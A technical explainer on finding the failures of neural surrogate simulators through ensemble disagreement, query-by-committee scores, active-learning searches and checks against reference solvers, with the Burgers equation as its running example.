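# Finding failures of neural simulators by ensemble disagreement and comparison with reference solvers

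## Neural simulators, reference solvers and why failures are hard to find

A neural simulator, or surrogate, is a neural network trained to reproduce the output of a reference solver, a classical numerical program that computes how a physical system behaves from the equations that govern it. The surrogate runs in a fraction of the time the solver takes. The solver's accuracy is well understood, but the surrogate's depends on how closely a case resembles its training data. Engineers use surrogates when they need to run the same kind of simulation many thousands of times, for example to search for a good design or to predict the effects of a controller's actions before it takes them.

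A surrogate with an excellent average score can still be badly wrong on particular inputs. The two main ways to find those inputs are to train several surrogates for the same task and look for inputs on which they disagree, or to run the reference solver on chosen inputs and measure how far the surrogate's output differs from the solver's. Most of the evidence on both methods comes from surrogates of differential equations and from machine-learned interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them in place of a quantum-mechanical calculation.

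### An example: the Burgers equation

A partial differential equation relates the rate at which a quantity changes over time to the way it varies across space. The one-dimensional Burgers equation is a small one that already shows some of the difficulties of fluid flow:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = (ν/π) ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is a fluid's velocity at position x and time t, and ν is the fluid's viscosity, or internal friction. The term u ∂u/∂x lets fast fluid catch up with slower fluid ahead of it, so a smooth wave steepens into a front. The viscous term on the right smooths out differences in velocity. The wave dies away gently when ν is large, and the front becomes almost a jump when ν is small.

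The input is a viscosity and an initial condition, which is the velocity profile at time zero. The output is u at all later times. A finite-difference solver computes it by placing grid points along the line, replacing each derivative with differences between neighbouring values, and advancing in small time steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation. Low viscosity requires a fine grid because it produces narrow fronts, and a grid cannot represent a front narrower than its spacing.

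Musekamp, Kalimuthu and colleagues (2024) used this equation as a test problem in *Active Learning for Neural PDE Solvers*, and their set-up is a convenient running example. They drew the viscosity from 0.001 to 1 on a logarithmic scale, so each factor of ten gets an equal share of the draws. The initial condition is the sum of two sine waves with random heights and phases, each with one to four periods across the domain. The program sets the profile to zero outside a random window in one case in ten, and flips its sign in one case in ten. The solver uses 1,024 grid points and takes 0.52 seconds per history when it runs thousands together on a graphics processor.

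Their surrogate is a network with about 3.4 million parameters. It takes the velocity profile at one moment, together with the viscosity, and returns the change to the next moment. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions are close to the solver's output on a set of example histories, initially 256. To produce a whole history, called a rollout, the surrogate feeds each output back in as the next input, forty times. Musekamp and colleagues trained on stretches of only two steps, so in a full rollout the network has to continue from its own slightly wrong states, and an early error affects every later step. A low error on single steps is therefore a poor guide to the error of a long prediction. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, list this gap among the places where the number researchers report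 differs from the number a user needs.

The same review explains why users cannot check every answer against the solver. If training took N solver runs, the surrogate saves no compute until it has been used for more than N queries. Huang and colleagues measured this break-even point for Darcy flow, the seepage of a fluid through porous material, and found that it exceeded thirty thousand queries for errors below 1%. Running the solver alongside each of those queries would cancel the saving.

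### Error, failure and what an average hides

To compare a prediction with the solver's output, researchers often use the relative L2 error. Write u for the solver's output and û for the surrogate's. Then

relative L2 error = ‖û − u‖ / ‖u‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all grid points and all recorded times. A value of 0.01, or 1%, means that the mismatch is a hundredth of the size of the solution itself. A failure is an input on which the error exceeds a limit fixed in advance. The right limit depends on the use; 10% will do for illustration.

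Suppose a tester tries 10,000 inputs. The error is 0.5% on 9,900 of them and 50% on the other 100. The average is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50%, or just under 1%. Someone who reads only the average will think the surrogate is about 1% wrong everywhere, but no input in the set has an error of about 1%. If the failures are ten times rarer, they add only 0.05 percentage points, and the average still rounds to 0.5%.

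Small test sets may miss rare failures. If one input in a hundred fails, a random sample of 100 inputs contains no failures about 37% of the time. Even if 1,000 random tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, the surrogate would fail about 90 times over the 30,000 queries it needs to save as much compute as it took to build.

Real surrogates show the same lopsided pattern. After training on 1,024 randomly chosen Burgers histories, the network of Musekamp and colleagues had a median error of 0.0008, measured as a root mean square in the units of u. The error at the 99th percentile was 0.0165, about twenty times the median. The overall error across the test set was 0.016, about the same as the 99th percentile, which is only possible if the worst 1% of inputs, roughly twenty of the 2,048 test histories, contributed more than half of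 the total.

Those twenty were rare cases from the same random generator as the training data. Failures also arise from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on. For example, a viscosity of 0.0005 or an initial wave with eight periods is outside the Burgers surrogate's training range, so the surrogate's test score no longer applies.

Searches for failures in this field usually draw candidates from a pool, a large set of inputs that nobody has yet run through the solver. Generating a candidate takes almost no compute, since each one is just a viscosity and a few random numbers describing two waves. Musekamp and colleagues used a pool of 100,000. Most of the compute goes into finding out which candidates the surrogate gets wrong.

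### How far random testing can fall short

In October 2026, Roy, Yoo and colleagues compared random testing with deliberate search in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*. They simulated optical hardware for a Fourier neural operator. This network maps one whole field to another partly by reweighting its spatial frequencies, which lenses can do with light. Each simulated device has 32 alignment and manufacturing settings that may vary within a tolerance. For each of 120 trained models, the researchers recorded the worst error among 200 random devices within tolerance, then used gradient steps and evolutionary algorithms to search for a device with high error.

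The device found by search was worse than the random ones in every model, by a factor of 1.08 to 3.10, with a median of 1.79. The gap remained even when the researchers drew 100,000 random devices for four of the models, the worst of which reached only 47% to 68% of the error that the search had found. In eleven models of a heat exchanger, the error in mean pressure exceeded 1% for the searched device but for none of 1,000 random devices.

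Roy and colleagues give a rough reason. They assume the error is a sum of equal contributions from D settings, each varying uniformly. The worst case is then about √(3D / (2 ln N)) times as far above the mean as the worst of N random draws. With 32 settings, that factor is 3.01 for 200 draws and 2.64 for 1,000. It falls slowly as N grows because it depends on N only through the square root of ln N. They offer this only as intuition, and several of their measured gaps were larger.

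Nobody built a device in the study, and the search varied hardware tolerances, not the inputs to the equation. A search also gives only a lower bound, since a worse device may exist. For searches over inputs, Roy and colleagues cite their group's earlier work on surrogates of nuclear thermal hydraulics, where changing a few input values raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%.

### Why the location of failures matters for safety

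Some proposals for making AI systems safe rely on a proof that the system behaves acceptably according to a mathematical model of the world. The proof applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Cao and Bansal (2026) make this argument for robots in *When World Models Lie*. A safety filter overrides a robot's chosen action when a computed safety value falls too low. That value can carry a formal guarantee when engineers know the equations of motion, but newer filters compute it inside a learned model, so it inherits the model's errors. In one test, the model was trained on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car on ordinary ground. Cao and Bansal then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The existing filters they tried did not react strongly enough, and the car hit the obstacles.

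A neural simulator may meet conditions it predicts badly by chance, such as slippery ground, but a planner that optimises against the simulator can cause worse failures because it chooses the inputs. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) gives a simple bound for a network that proposes laser pulses and a surrogate that scores them. For any pulse, the surrogate's predicted distance from the target differs from the distance the full physics code would find by at most the surrogate's error on that pulse. The bound does not depend on average error, so if the network settles on a pulse where the surrogate is badly wrong, the predicted result can look perfect while the real one is far off.

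Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this in world models, networks that predict how a scene will change in response to a robot's actions. Their planner draws 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new candidates around those, and repeats. After every round, they executed the plan in the environment's own simulator, which serves here as the reference solver. On a task of steering through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Some plans score well only because the model underestimates their cost, and a longer search can find more of them.

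Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. In the door task, some position labels in the training data also did not match the images, and the planner exploited the mismatch. Distribution shift does not explain every failure. On a task of moving a cube with a robot arm, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems solved earlier. Keeping every action within the range of the training data did not change that rate, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions in unusual ways.

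The same problem occurs in the design of physical devices. *HFORD* (2026), which covers on-chip inductors, calls it the "optimization illusion". The surrogate predicts that the finished design meets its target, but the electromagnetic solver shows that it is far off, even though the surrogate was accurate on held-out test data.

### Two signals and their price

It is hard to detect a single model's mistakes from its own predictions, so the evidence has to come from outside the model. Tian and colleagues tried to separate failing plans from working ones using scores computed from the model's prediction. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the predicted cost reached 0.51 on the door task and 0.55 on the cube task, and the best of the other scores reached 0.63.

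Other models are one source of evidence about where a surrogate fails. Several surrogates trained for the same task, sometimes differing only in their random starting point, form an ensemble or committee, and the spread of their predictions on an input is their disagreement. Measuring disagreement doesn't require the correct answer, so it can be done for every candidate in the pool, though the extra models must be trained and run. On the Burgers problem, Musekamp and colleagues' full experiment took 21.6 hours with a committee of two and 15.6 hours with random selection, which needs no committee.

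However, disagreement only compares the models with each other, and models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal mapped an ensemble's disagreement for their simulated car and found it low everywhere, including in the slippery zone.

Failures can also be found by comparing the surrogate with a reference solver. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) treats the solver as an oracle and defines the surrogate's error as the difference between their outputs on the same input. This measures the error directly, up to any inaccuracy in the solver. In some physical systems, a tiny change in input correctly produces a large change in output, so only a new solver run on the changed input can show whether a jump in the surrogate's output is a mistake.

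The reference solver takes 0.52 seconds per Burgers candidate, so solving the whole pool of 100,000 would take more than fourteen hours, even though Burgers is a one-dimensional problem chosen partly because its solver is fast. Solving only the 1,000 candidates with the highest disagreement would take under nine minutes. Whether the failures are among those 1,000 depends on how closely disagreement follows error.

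## Turning disagreement between models into a score

Sorting a pool of candidates by disagreement requires one score per candidate. To compute it, one trains several networks for the same task, runs each on the candidate, measures how far apart their predictions are at every point and time, and averages the result.

### The query-by-committee formula

Musekamp and colleagues score a candidate by the variance across a committee, a method known as query by committee. Write ψ for a candidate, which in the Burgers problem means one initial condition together with one viscosity. Its score is

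a(ψ) = 1/(N_t N_x N_c) · Σ_j Σ_k (1/M) Σ_m ‖û_m(t_j, x_k) − ū(t_j, x_k)‖²

M is the number of members, indexed by m. û_m(t_j, x_k) is member m's prediction for time t_j at grid point x_k, and ū(t_j, x_k) is the mean of all M predictions. The double bars denote the squared difference, summed over physical quantities if the surrogate predicts several, such as density and pressure. N_c is the number of those quantities, N_t the number of recorded times and N_x the number of grid points. The part after the first two sums is the variance at one place and time, and the rest of the formula averages it over the whole history.

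The Burgers surrogate predicts one quantity at 41 recorded times on a 256-point grid, which is coarser than the solver's. Its score is the average of the 41 × 256 = 10,496 variances. With a committee of two, each variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the predictions. If one member predicts a velocity of 0.50 and the other 0.54, the mean is 0.52 and the variance is 0.0004.

### Making the members differ

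Identical networks would give every candidate a score of zero. The easiest way to make them differ is to change the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Many parameter settings fit the same data about equally well, and training from a new start usually ends at a different one. Chung, Lockwood and Caers (2026), in *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion*, explain why this helps to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their surrogate predicts the magnetic signal that an aircraft records above a given piece of ground. The members give almost the same answer near the training data, where the examples constrain them, but extrapolate differently far from it.

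Another option is to give each member different training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, tried bagging, which trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the full set, so that each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made their results worse, and varying only the starting parameters and data order was enough. They recommended five members by default. Builders of surrogates have mostly followed this approach. The chemistry surrogates in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) form ensembles of five that differ only in the seed, and the car-bumper surrogates in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) form an ensemble of ten, with seeds 0 to 9.

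In *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained about 46,000 surrogates of four designs, varying the seed, the training set and the points at which the surrogate sees the solution. The seed often accounted for the largest share of the variation in error. Even so, ensembles that varied only the seed could understate the uncertainty, particularly for an individual input, and they conclude that the training data should vary too. This need not contradict the bagging result, because bagging removes examples from each member's training set, whereas someone with a solver can generate a new full-size training set for each member, though this requires more solver runs.

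Training networks on different data does not guarantee that they make different mistakes. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of a network from the same starting parameters on separate parts of a data set. With small learning rates or large batches, the copies tended to end up in the same basin, a region of parameter space where the error does not rise along the straight line between the two networks. Networks from the same basin made the same mistakes more often than networks from different basins. The experiments used image classifiers and would be worth repeating on surrogates.

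Members can also have different architectures. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, suggested mixing networks of different shapes, or even combining networks with other kinds of model. But a weak member can dominate the score. If two members predict 1.0, the third predicts 1.6 and the solver's value is 1.0, the spread mostly measures the third member's error. A builder can't always exclude the weak architecture beforehand, since Yen and colleagues found that the ranking of architectures can reverse when the number and placement of the output points change.

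A design that needs less computation trains one large network body with several small output layers, or heads. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) applies it to MACE, a network used as an interatomic potential. The body turns the surroundings of each atom into a list of numbers, and each head turns that list into an energy. The disagreement is the standard deviation of the heads' energies or forces. The score for a single atom is the average of the standard deviations of its three force components. Because all the heads receive the same list, the disagreement can miss differences that the body fails to represent. If the body maps two quite different arrangements of atoms to nearly the same list, each head will give both arrangements nearly the same energy, and the disagreement will not reveal the difference.

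### Choices that change the ranking

The variance formula is one of several reasonable scores, and different scores can rank different candidates first. Suppose that two Burgers surrogates each predict three candidates. Candidate A is a wave with a typical height of 1, and the predictions differ by 0.1 everywhere. Candidate B has the same typical height, but the surrogates place a steep front in slightly different positions, so their predictions differ by 1 on 5% of the points and agree elsewhere. Candidate C is a wave with a typical height of 0.1, and the predictions differ by 0.03 everywhere.

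| Candidate | Variance score | Mean absolute difference | Root-mean-square difference relative to wave height |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: moderate difference everywhere | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 10% |
| B: misplaced front | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 22% |
| C: small wave | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 30% |

The variance score ranks B highest, the absolute difference ranks A highest, and the relative difference ranks C highest.

Disagreement between models can be scored by their variance or by their absolute difference. Variance squares the differences, so a few large ones count more than many moderate ones. Musekamp and colleagues note that selecting by variance matches the aim of reducing squared error. On the Burgers problem, they also tried to reduce mean absolute error. When they trained on absolute error, choosing new training data by the absolute difference between members reduced that error, but choosing by variance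 improved little over random choice. Chung and colleagues take the standard deviation at each of fifteen recording times and then average. This behaves much like the absolute difference, since with two members the standard deviation at a point is exactly half the absolute difference.

**Absolute or relative scale.** An absolute score favours inputs with large outputs, because a 2% difference on a tall wave can be bigger than a 10% difference on a tiny one. Cesar, Dymchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Simulate*, had the same problem when they used the training loss to find difficult inputs, so they divided the loss by the size of the solver's state. For a candidate that the solver has not run, the score has to use the ensemble mean instead. They also added a small constant to the denominator. A Burgers score would need one too, because viscous waves fade to almost nothing,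 and dividing by a value near zero would make the score huge.

Some surrogates, such as that of Chung and colleagues, avoid the problem by predicting logarithms, which makes predictions of 1 and 2 as far apart as predictions of 100 and 200. Interatomic potentials need a different correction, because a molecule's energy is a sum over its atoms and tends to grow with their number. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, divide each energy by the number of atoms and each variance by the square of that number. Without this, ranking a mixed set of molecules by disagreement would partly rank them by size.

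Disagreement can be measured over a full rollout or a short stretch. Musekamp and colleagues compare the members' full rollouts, so accumulated error counts towards the score. Cesar and colleagues start all members from a state that the solver computed, advance them by the short stretch used in training, and take the variance of their predictions at the last step. This takes almost no extra computation because training already produces those predictions, but it leaves accumulated error out of the score, which is a drawback for anyone who will use the surrogate for long predictions. The method also needs a solver state to start from, so it cannot score an unsolved candidate. Cesar and colleagues therefore train a second network on pairs of inputs and scores, which proposes new inputs likely to score highly. Full rollouts are a problem in chaotic systems, where even two very accurate members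 end up far apart.

**The whole field or one quantity.** Engineers often want a single quantity, such as the drag on a car, rather than the pressure at every point on its surface. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) computed the spread in drag for a five-member ensemble in two ways. The first combined the variances at each surface point as if the deviations at different points were independent. The second computed the drag from each member's complete prediction and took the spread of the five results. This spread was 15 to 22 times larger than the first.

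This is because a member that predicts too much pressure at one point on the rear window probably does so at neighbouring points too. Take 100 points that contribute equally to the drag, each with a standard deviation of σ. If the deviations are independent, they largely cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 10σ. If they all rise and fall together, the total has a standard deviation of 100σ. A user who cares about drag should therefore compute it for each member before comparing members. However, the resulting spread may not identify the cars with the worst drag predictions, since Tangsali and colleagues did not find a consistent relation between the spread and the error in drag.

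To act on a score, a user also needs a threshold. Chung and colleagues compute the score on validation data similar to the training data and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. Inputs above it go to the solver, including about one in twenty ordinary inputs. Some of their calculations divide the sum of squares by M and others by M − 1, the usual small-sample correction. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of inputs if the same number of members scores each one. But with five members, dividing by M − 1 raises every standard deviation by about 12%, so a threshold set with one divisor is wrong for scores computed with the other.

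### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of M separate networks needs M training runs, M stored sets of parameters and M predictions per input. Tangsali and colleagues compared their five-member ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, which trains one network and then runs it repeatedly with random parts switched off. The ensemble needed five training runs and five predictions per car, while dropout needed one training run and 20 predictions per car. Running the ensemble members in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

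Scoring the Burgers pool with a committee of two takes eight million network evaluations (100,000 candidates × 40 steps × 2 members), which still take far less compute than running the reference solver on the whole pool.

Small committees also give noisy scores. If the members' predictions at a point were independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation would have a relative standard error of roughly 1/√(2(M − 1)) for M members. Tangsali and colleagues calculate this as 35% for five members, and the same formula gives 71% for two. Averaging over thousands of points reduces the noise, but by less than if the points were independent, because neighbouring points deviate together. Musekamp and colleagues nevertheless found two members sufficient for choosing training data.

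### How disagreement relates to error

For squared error there is an exact relation between disagreement and error. Take one point and one time. Let y be the solver's value, v_m the prediction of member m, and v̄ the mean of the M predictions. Each member's error splits into two parts:

v_m − y = (v_m − v̄) + (v̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the members. The right-hand side gives the average of (v_m − v̄)², plus (v̄ − y)², plus a cross term, which is 2(v̄ − y) times the average of (v_m − v̄). Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the cross term vanishes, leaving

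average of (v_m − y)² = (v̄ − y)² + average of (v_m − v̄)²

The average squared error of the ensemble members equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the variance of the members' predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby called this variance the ambiguity, and the identity is known as the ambiguity decomposition. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that it also holds for weighted averages if the weights are positive and add up to one.

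Suppose that the solver's value is 0, and that three members predict 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Their squared errors are 0.64, 1.00 and 1.44, with an average of 1.027. The ensemble mean is 1.0, so its squared error is 1.000, and the variance is 0.027. Disagreement accounts for less than 3% of the error. If the members instead predict −1, 0 and 1, their average squared error is 0.667. The ensemble mean is exactly right, and disagreement accounts for all of the error:

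| Members' predictions | Members' average squared error | Squared error of the ensemble mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.027 | 1.000 | 0.027 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |

By this measure the members in the upper row are worse, yet their disagreement is about 25 times smaller.

A square cannot be negative, so the variance is a lower bound on the members' average squared error. The bound holds at every point and time, so it also holds for the query-by-committee score. If the score on an input is 0.0004, at least one member has a root-mean-square error of 0.02 or more on it. A tester whose limit on this error is 0.01 has therefore found a failure without running the solver.

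The bound does not show which member is wrong, and the user may be running a different one. Musekamp and colleagues, for example, measure the error of only the first member of their committee. The bound also does not apply to the ensemble mean, whose error can be zero when the disagreement is large, as in the lower row of the table. Many users use the mean as their prediction, and for them a high score can be a false alarm.

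The error can be arbitrarily large even when the score is low. Disagreement contains no information about the shared error, which is the squared error of the ensemble mean, because adding the same amount to every prediction changes that error but not the variance.

The algebra alone gives no reason to expect disagreement to rank inputs by error, so any reason has to come from how the members were trained. Krogh and Vedelsby argue that if all members fit the same examples closely, both error and disagreement are small near those examples, so an input with high disagreement cannot be very close to any of them. Disagreement also measures error in an idealised case where the solver's value is like the prediction of one more member, drawn independently from the same distribution as the rest. The expected squared error of the mean of M members is then (M + 1)/(M − 1) times the expected variance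 of their predictions, or 1.5 times for five members. This assumption fails when the training data, the architecture or the training method pushes all members to the same side of the truth.

The identity depends on the error being squared. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which applies it to ensembles of AI forecasters, notes that Wood and colleagues extended it in 2023 to a wider family of measures called Bregman divergences. Absolute error is not in that family, but the gap between two ensemble members' predictions still gives a lower bound on it. The distances from the true value to the two predictions add up to at least that gap, so the average absolute error of the two is at least half the gap.

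### Where the idea came from

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced the committee method, in which a learner chooses its own training examples. The learner trains an even number of committee members on the same data, then asks for the correct answer on an input that half of them label positive and half negative. In the simplest case, a teacher holds a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner names a number and is told whether it is too high or too low. The answers so far confine the secret to an interval, and a randomly chosen question usually falls outside it and teaches nothing. Two committee members each guess a number inside the interval. They disagree only about questions that fall between their guesses, so the learner asks one of those, and the answer always shrinks the interval. The expected error then falls exponentially with the number of questions,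 compared with roughly one over that number for random questions. Seung and colleagues found similar behaviour for a simple linear classifier.

They assumed that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly. Training picks committee members at random from all the settings that fit the teacher's answers so far, which always include a correct one. But a neural simulator usually cannot reproduce its solver exactly, so the solver may lie outside what the committee can represent.

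Krogh and Vedelsby extended the method to continuous outputs two years later. They trained five small networks on a square wave, a function that jumps between two values, and added examples one at a time, each time choosing from 800 random inputs the one on which the networks disagreed most. Over forty runs, this gave a lower error than adding random examples, and the results varied less from run to run. They also tried withholding different examples from each network, which makes the networks differ and gives an estimate of each one's error. The effect on accuracy depended on the set-up, and they could not say when to expect an improvement.

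Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in a 2016 paper, which appeared at a conference in 2017. They aimed to make a network's confidence estimates trustworthy. Each network predicts a variance along with its answer, and the ensemble adds the average of those variances to the spread of the answers. On a small test problem with noisy data, they found that this sum measured uncertainty better than the spread of answers from ordinary networks trained on squared error.

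Solver output has no such noise, since the same input always gives the same result, so the meaning of a predicted variance is less clear for a surrogate. Tolloso and colleagues interpret it as the network's estimate of its own remaining error on a given molecule. They use ensembles of ten and test how well the predicted variance, the disagreement and their sum each indicate where the error is large.

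## Searching for inputs on which the models disagree

Once every candidate has a score, a tester can search for the ones on which the models differ most. Most of the search methods come from active learning, in which a model's builder chooses the training examples instead of drawing them at random. A builder and a tester can use the same search to choose inputs for the solver, the builder because the surrogate should learn most from them and the tester because the surrogate is more likely to fail on them. However, active-learning studies report how accurate the surrogate becomes after training on the chosen inputs, which is only indirect evidence of how many of those inputs were failures.

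### Ranking a pool

The simplest search is greedy or top-K selection: score every candidate in the pool, sort them, and run the solver on the K highest. Stochastic batch active learning (SBAL), which Kirsch and colleagues proposed in 2023, leaves the choice partly to chance. It draws candidates with probability

p(ψ) ∝ a(ψ)^m

where a(ψ) is the disagreement score of candidate ψ, and m sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 candidates score 100 times as high as the rest. With m = 0, all candidates are equally likely, so about 1% of the draws come from those 1,000. With m = 1 about half do, and with m = 2 about 99% do. As m grows, SBAL turns into top-K selection.

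Musekamp and colleagues compared these methods in AL4PDE, the benchmark that contains the Burgers example. It covers four equations: Burgers, Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (whose solutions are chaotic), an equation that combines several wave and diffusion effects, and compressible Navier–Stokes (which describes the flow of gases). The program first trains a committee on a small random set. In each of several rounds, it then scores a pool of 100,000 candidates, runs the solver on a batch of them, adds the results to the training set and retrains the committee. The comparison also included random selection and some methods that ignore disagreement and spread the batch over the network's internal representation of the candidates.

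Active selection reduced the average error by up to 71% compared with random selection. Most of the gain came from the hardest inputs, as the errors at the 95th and 99th percentiles fell much further than the median, which improved little if at all. Greedy selection was less reliable than SBAL and could do worse than random selection.

The correlation between disagreement and error ranged from 0.41 to 0.94, depending on the equation. At the top of that range, sorting inputs by disagreement is close to sorting them by error. A tester working with a correlation of 0.41 will run the solver on many high-disagreement inputs that turn out to have ordinary errors.

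Repeated runs of the same method chose similar inputs, and data chosen with one surrogate also improved other surrogates. The difficult regions therefore depend at least partly on the equation, not only on the network. The inputs on which one surrogate fails are a reasonable first test for its successor.

In *Active Learning with Selective Time-Step Acquisition for PDEs* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues ran a similar comparison with far fewer solver runs. They started from 32 histories and a pool of 10,000, used a committee of two models, and added the equivalent of eight full histories in each of ten rounds. The table gives the logarithm of the committee's root-mean-square error, averaged over the rounds and five random seeds, so lower is better. The last column is for their own method, which solves only part of each history.

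| Equation | Random | Top-K by disagreement | SBAL | SBAL with selected time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | −2.88 | −3.12 | −3.39 | −3.67 |
| Korteweg–De Vries (solitary waves) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.28 | −0.35 |
| Incompressible Navier–Stokes | −0.42 | −0.39 | −0.46 | −0.53 |
| Compressible Navier–Stokes | 2.60 | 2.84 | 2.42 | 2.36 |

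Top-K selection did worse than random selection on three of the five equations, while SBAL, using the same scores, beat random selection on all five. The usual explanation is that high-scoring inputs cluster, so all eight picks may come from one small region of the input range. The network would then train on eight similar inputs and none from the rest of the range.

Near-duplicates add little to a network's training, but each one is still a failure. A tester who wants to list as many failing candidates as possible from a fixed pool should therefore start at the top of the ranking, despite the poor training results. SBAL is better for finding different kinds of failure, because the top of the ranking may contain several versions of the same one. Its selection probabilities are also known, so its results can help to estimate how common failures are.

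The average error can also hide changes in the large errors that matter to a tester. Kim and colleagues included a method that picks candidates spread across the network's internal representation, and its average error was higher than that of random selection on all five equations. On Burgers, however, this method, top-K selection and SBAL all reduced the errors at the 95th and 99th percentiles, though none of them reduced the median.

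Another difference is that a builder may want all members of the committee to improve, whereas a tester usually cares about one deployed surrogate. A better score for the tester is then the squared distance between the deployed surrogate's prediction and the mean of the other members' predictions. With a committee of two, this gives the same ranking as the variance. With five, it lowers the rank of candidates on which the outlier is not the deployed surrogate.

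The same ranking procedure works with scores that need no committee. *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* (2026) uses the residual, which is the difference between the two sides of the equation when the surrogate's predicted history is substituted into it. A residual can be large even where several models agree. But its scale depends on the viscosity and other coefficients, so the same residual can mean a small error in one case and a large one in another. The method therefore divides each candidate's residual by the residual of the solver's history for the training example with the closest coefficients. It then selects candidates by top-K or SBAL, as with disagreement.

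### Running the solver on single time steps

Successive states of one history resemble each other, so solving a whole history yields less new information than solving the same number of steps from many histories. A solver normally cannot skip ahead, since each step starts from the one before. Kim and colleagues therefore use the surrogate to compute the steps they want to skip. The solver starts from the surrogate's state at each selected step, and only the solver's steps enter the training set.

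The method chooses the steps using pairs of committee members, A and B, where A stands in for the solver and B for the surrogate. It rolls out B alone, then again with A replacing B at the selected steps, and measures how much closer the replacement brings the result to A's own rollout. The score for a selection is this improvement, averaged over all pairs and divided by the number of selected steps. If every step is selected, the improvement is twice the ordinary disagreement score. The search starts with all steps selected. It then flips each step between selected and unselected with 10% probability, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats this 100 times.

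In the first round, the method selected 35% of the steps on Burgers and between 11% and 22% on the other equations, mostly early ones. Combined with SBAL, it had the lowest average error in the table on every equation. Part of the gain comes from spreading solver time over more histories. When Kim and colleagues selected each step at random with a probability of 1/16, the error on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation was slightly lower than with their own method. But on Burgers, random selection beat plain SBAL only when the probability was 1/2.

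A single solver step measures the surrogate's error at one state and takes about a fortieth of the solver time of a full Burgers history. It does not measure the error of the whole rollout, which the failure limit usually refers to. The starting state also comes from the surrogate, so the real system might never reach it. Kim and colleagues checked this by starting from a single training history, which gave visibly wrong rollouts. Their method still beat SBAL and random selection, except in the early rounds on incompressible flow. They also compared the network's internal activity on the selected states with its activity on true states of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, and only a few of the selected states were far from the true ones. Single steps are more useful once a tester knows that a rollout fails and wants to find the step at which it goes wrong.

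### Generating inputs that are not in the pool

Scoring a randomly generated pool can only find failures that are in the pool. If the surrogate fails on one ten-millionth of the input range, a pool of 100,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing a failure, and a better score doesn't raise that chance. The alternative is to construct inputs with high scores directly.

A neural network makes this easier because it is differentiable. Backpropagation, which is used to train the network, can also compute how the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. In *A Plug-and-Play Query Synthesis Active Learning Framework for Neural PDE Solvers*, Wang, Go and colleagues (2025) use it to adjust the initial conditions, boundary conditions and coefficients of new candidates. Their method, PaPQS, backpropagates through the surrogate's whole predicted history. It maximises the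 expected information gain, a measure of how much a solver's answer should reduce uncertainty about the model, and also rewards differences between the inputs in a batch. They report that PaPQS consistently needed less data than existing methods. Cesar and colleagues, who developed a competing method, call the improvements modest, but they did not test PaPQS in their own experiments.

In their method, OGAS, the network that proposes inputs is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It produces solver inputs for a requested level of difficulty, measured by the surrogate's training loss or the committee's disagreement. The program requests difficulties between the average and five standard deviations above it, with harder levels more likely. It also draws some inputs uniformly so that no region is missed. The generator's training data over-represent the regions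 it has sampled most, so the program gives more weight to examples from other regions.

Cesar and colleagues tested OGAS on three two-dimensional problems with up to 308 input parameters, using three network designs and 10,000 solver runs per experiment. They measured errors on single steps, not on full rollouts. When the generator used disagreement, the worst error under uniform sampling was on average 1.47 times as high as under OGAS, and the 99th-percentile error was 1.32 times as high. The average error was slightly higher with OGAS. When the generator used the training loss instead, the ratios were 1.64 and 1.42.

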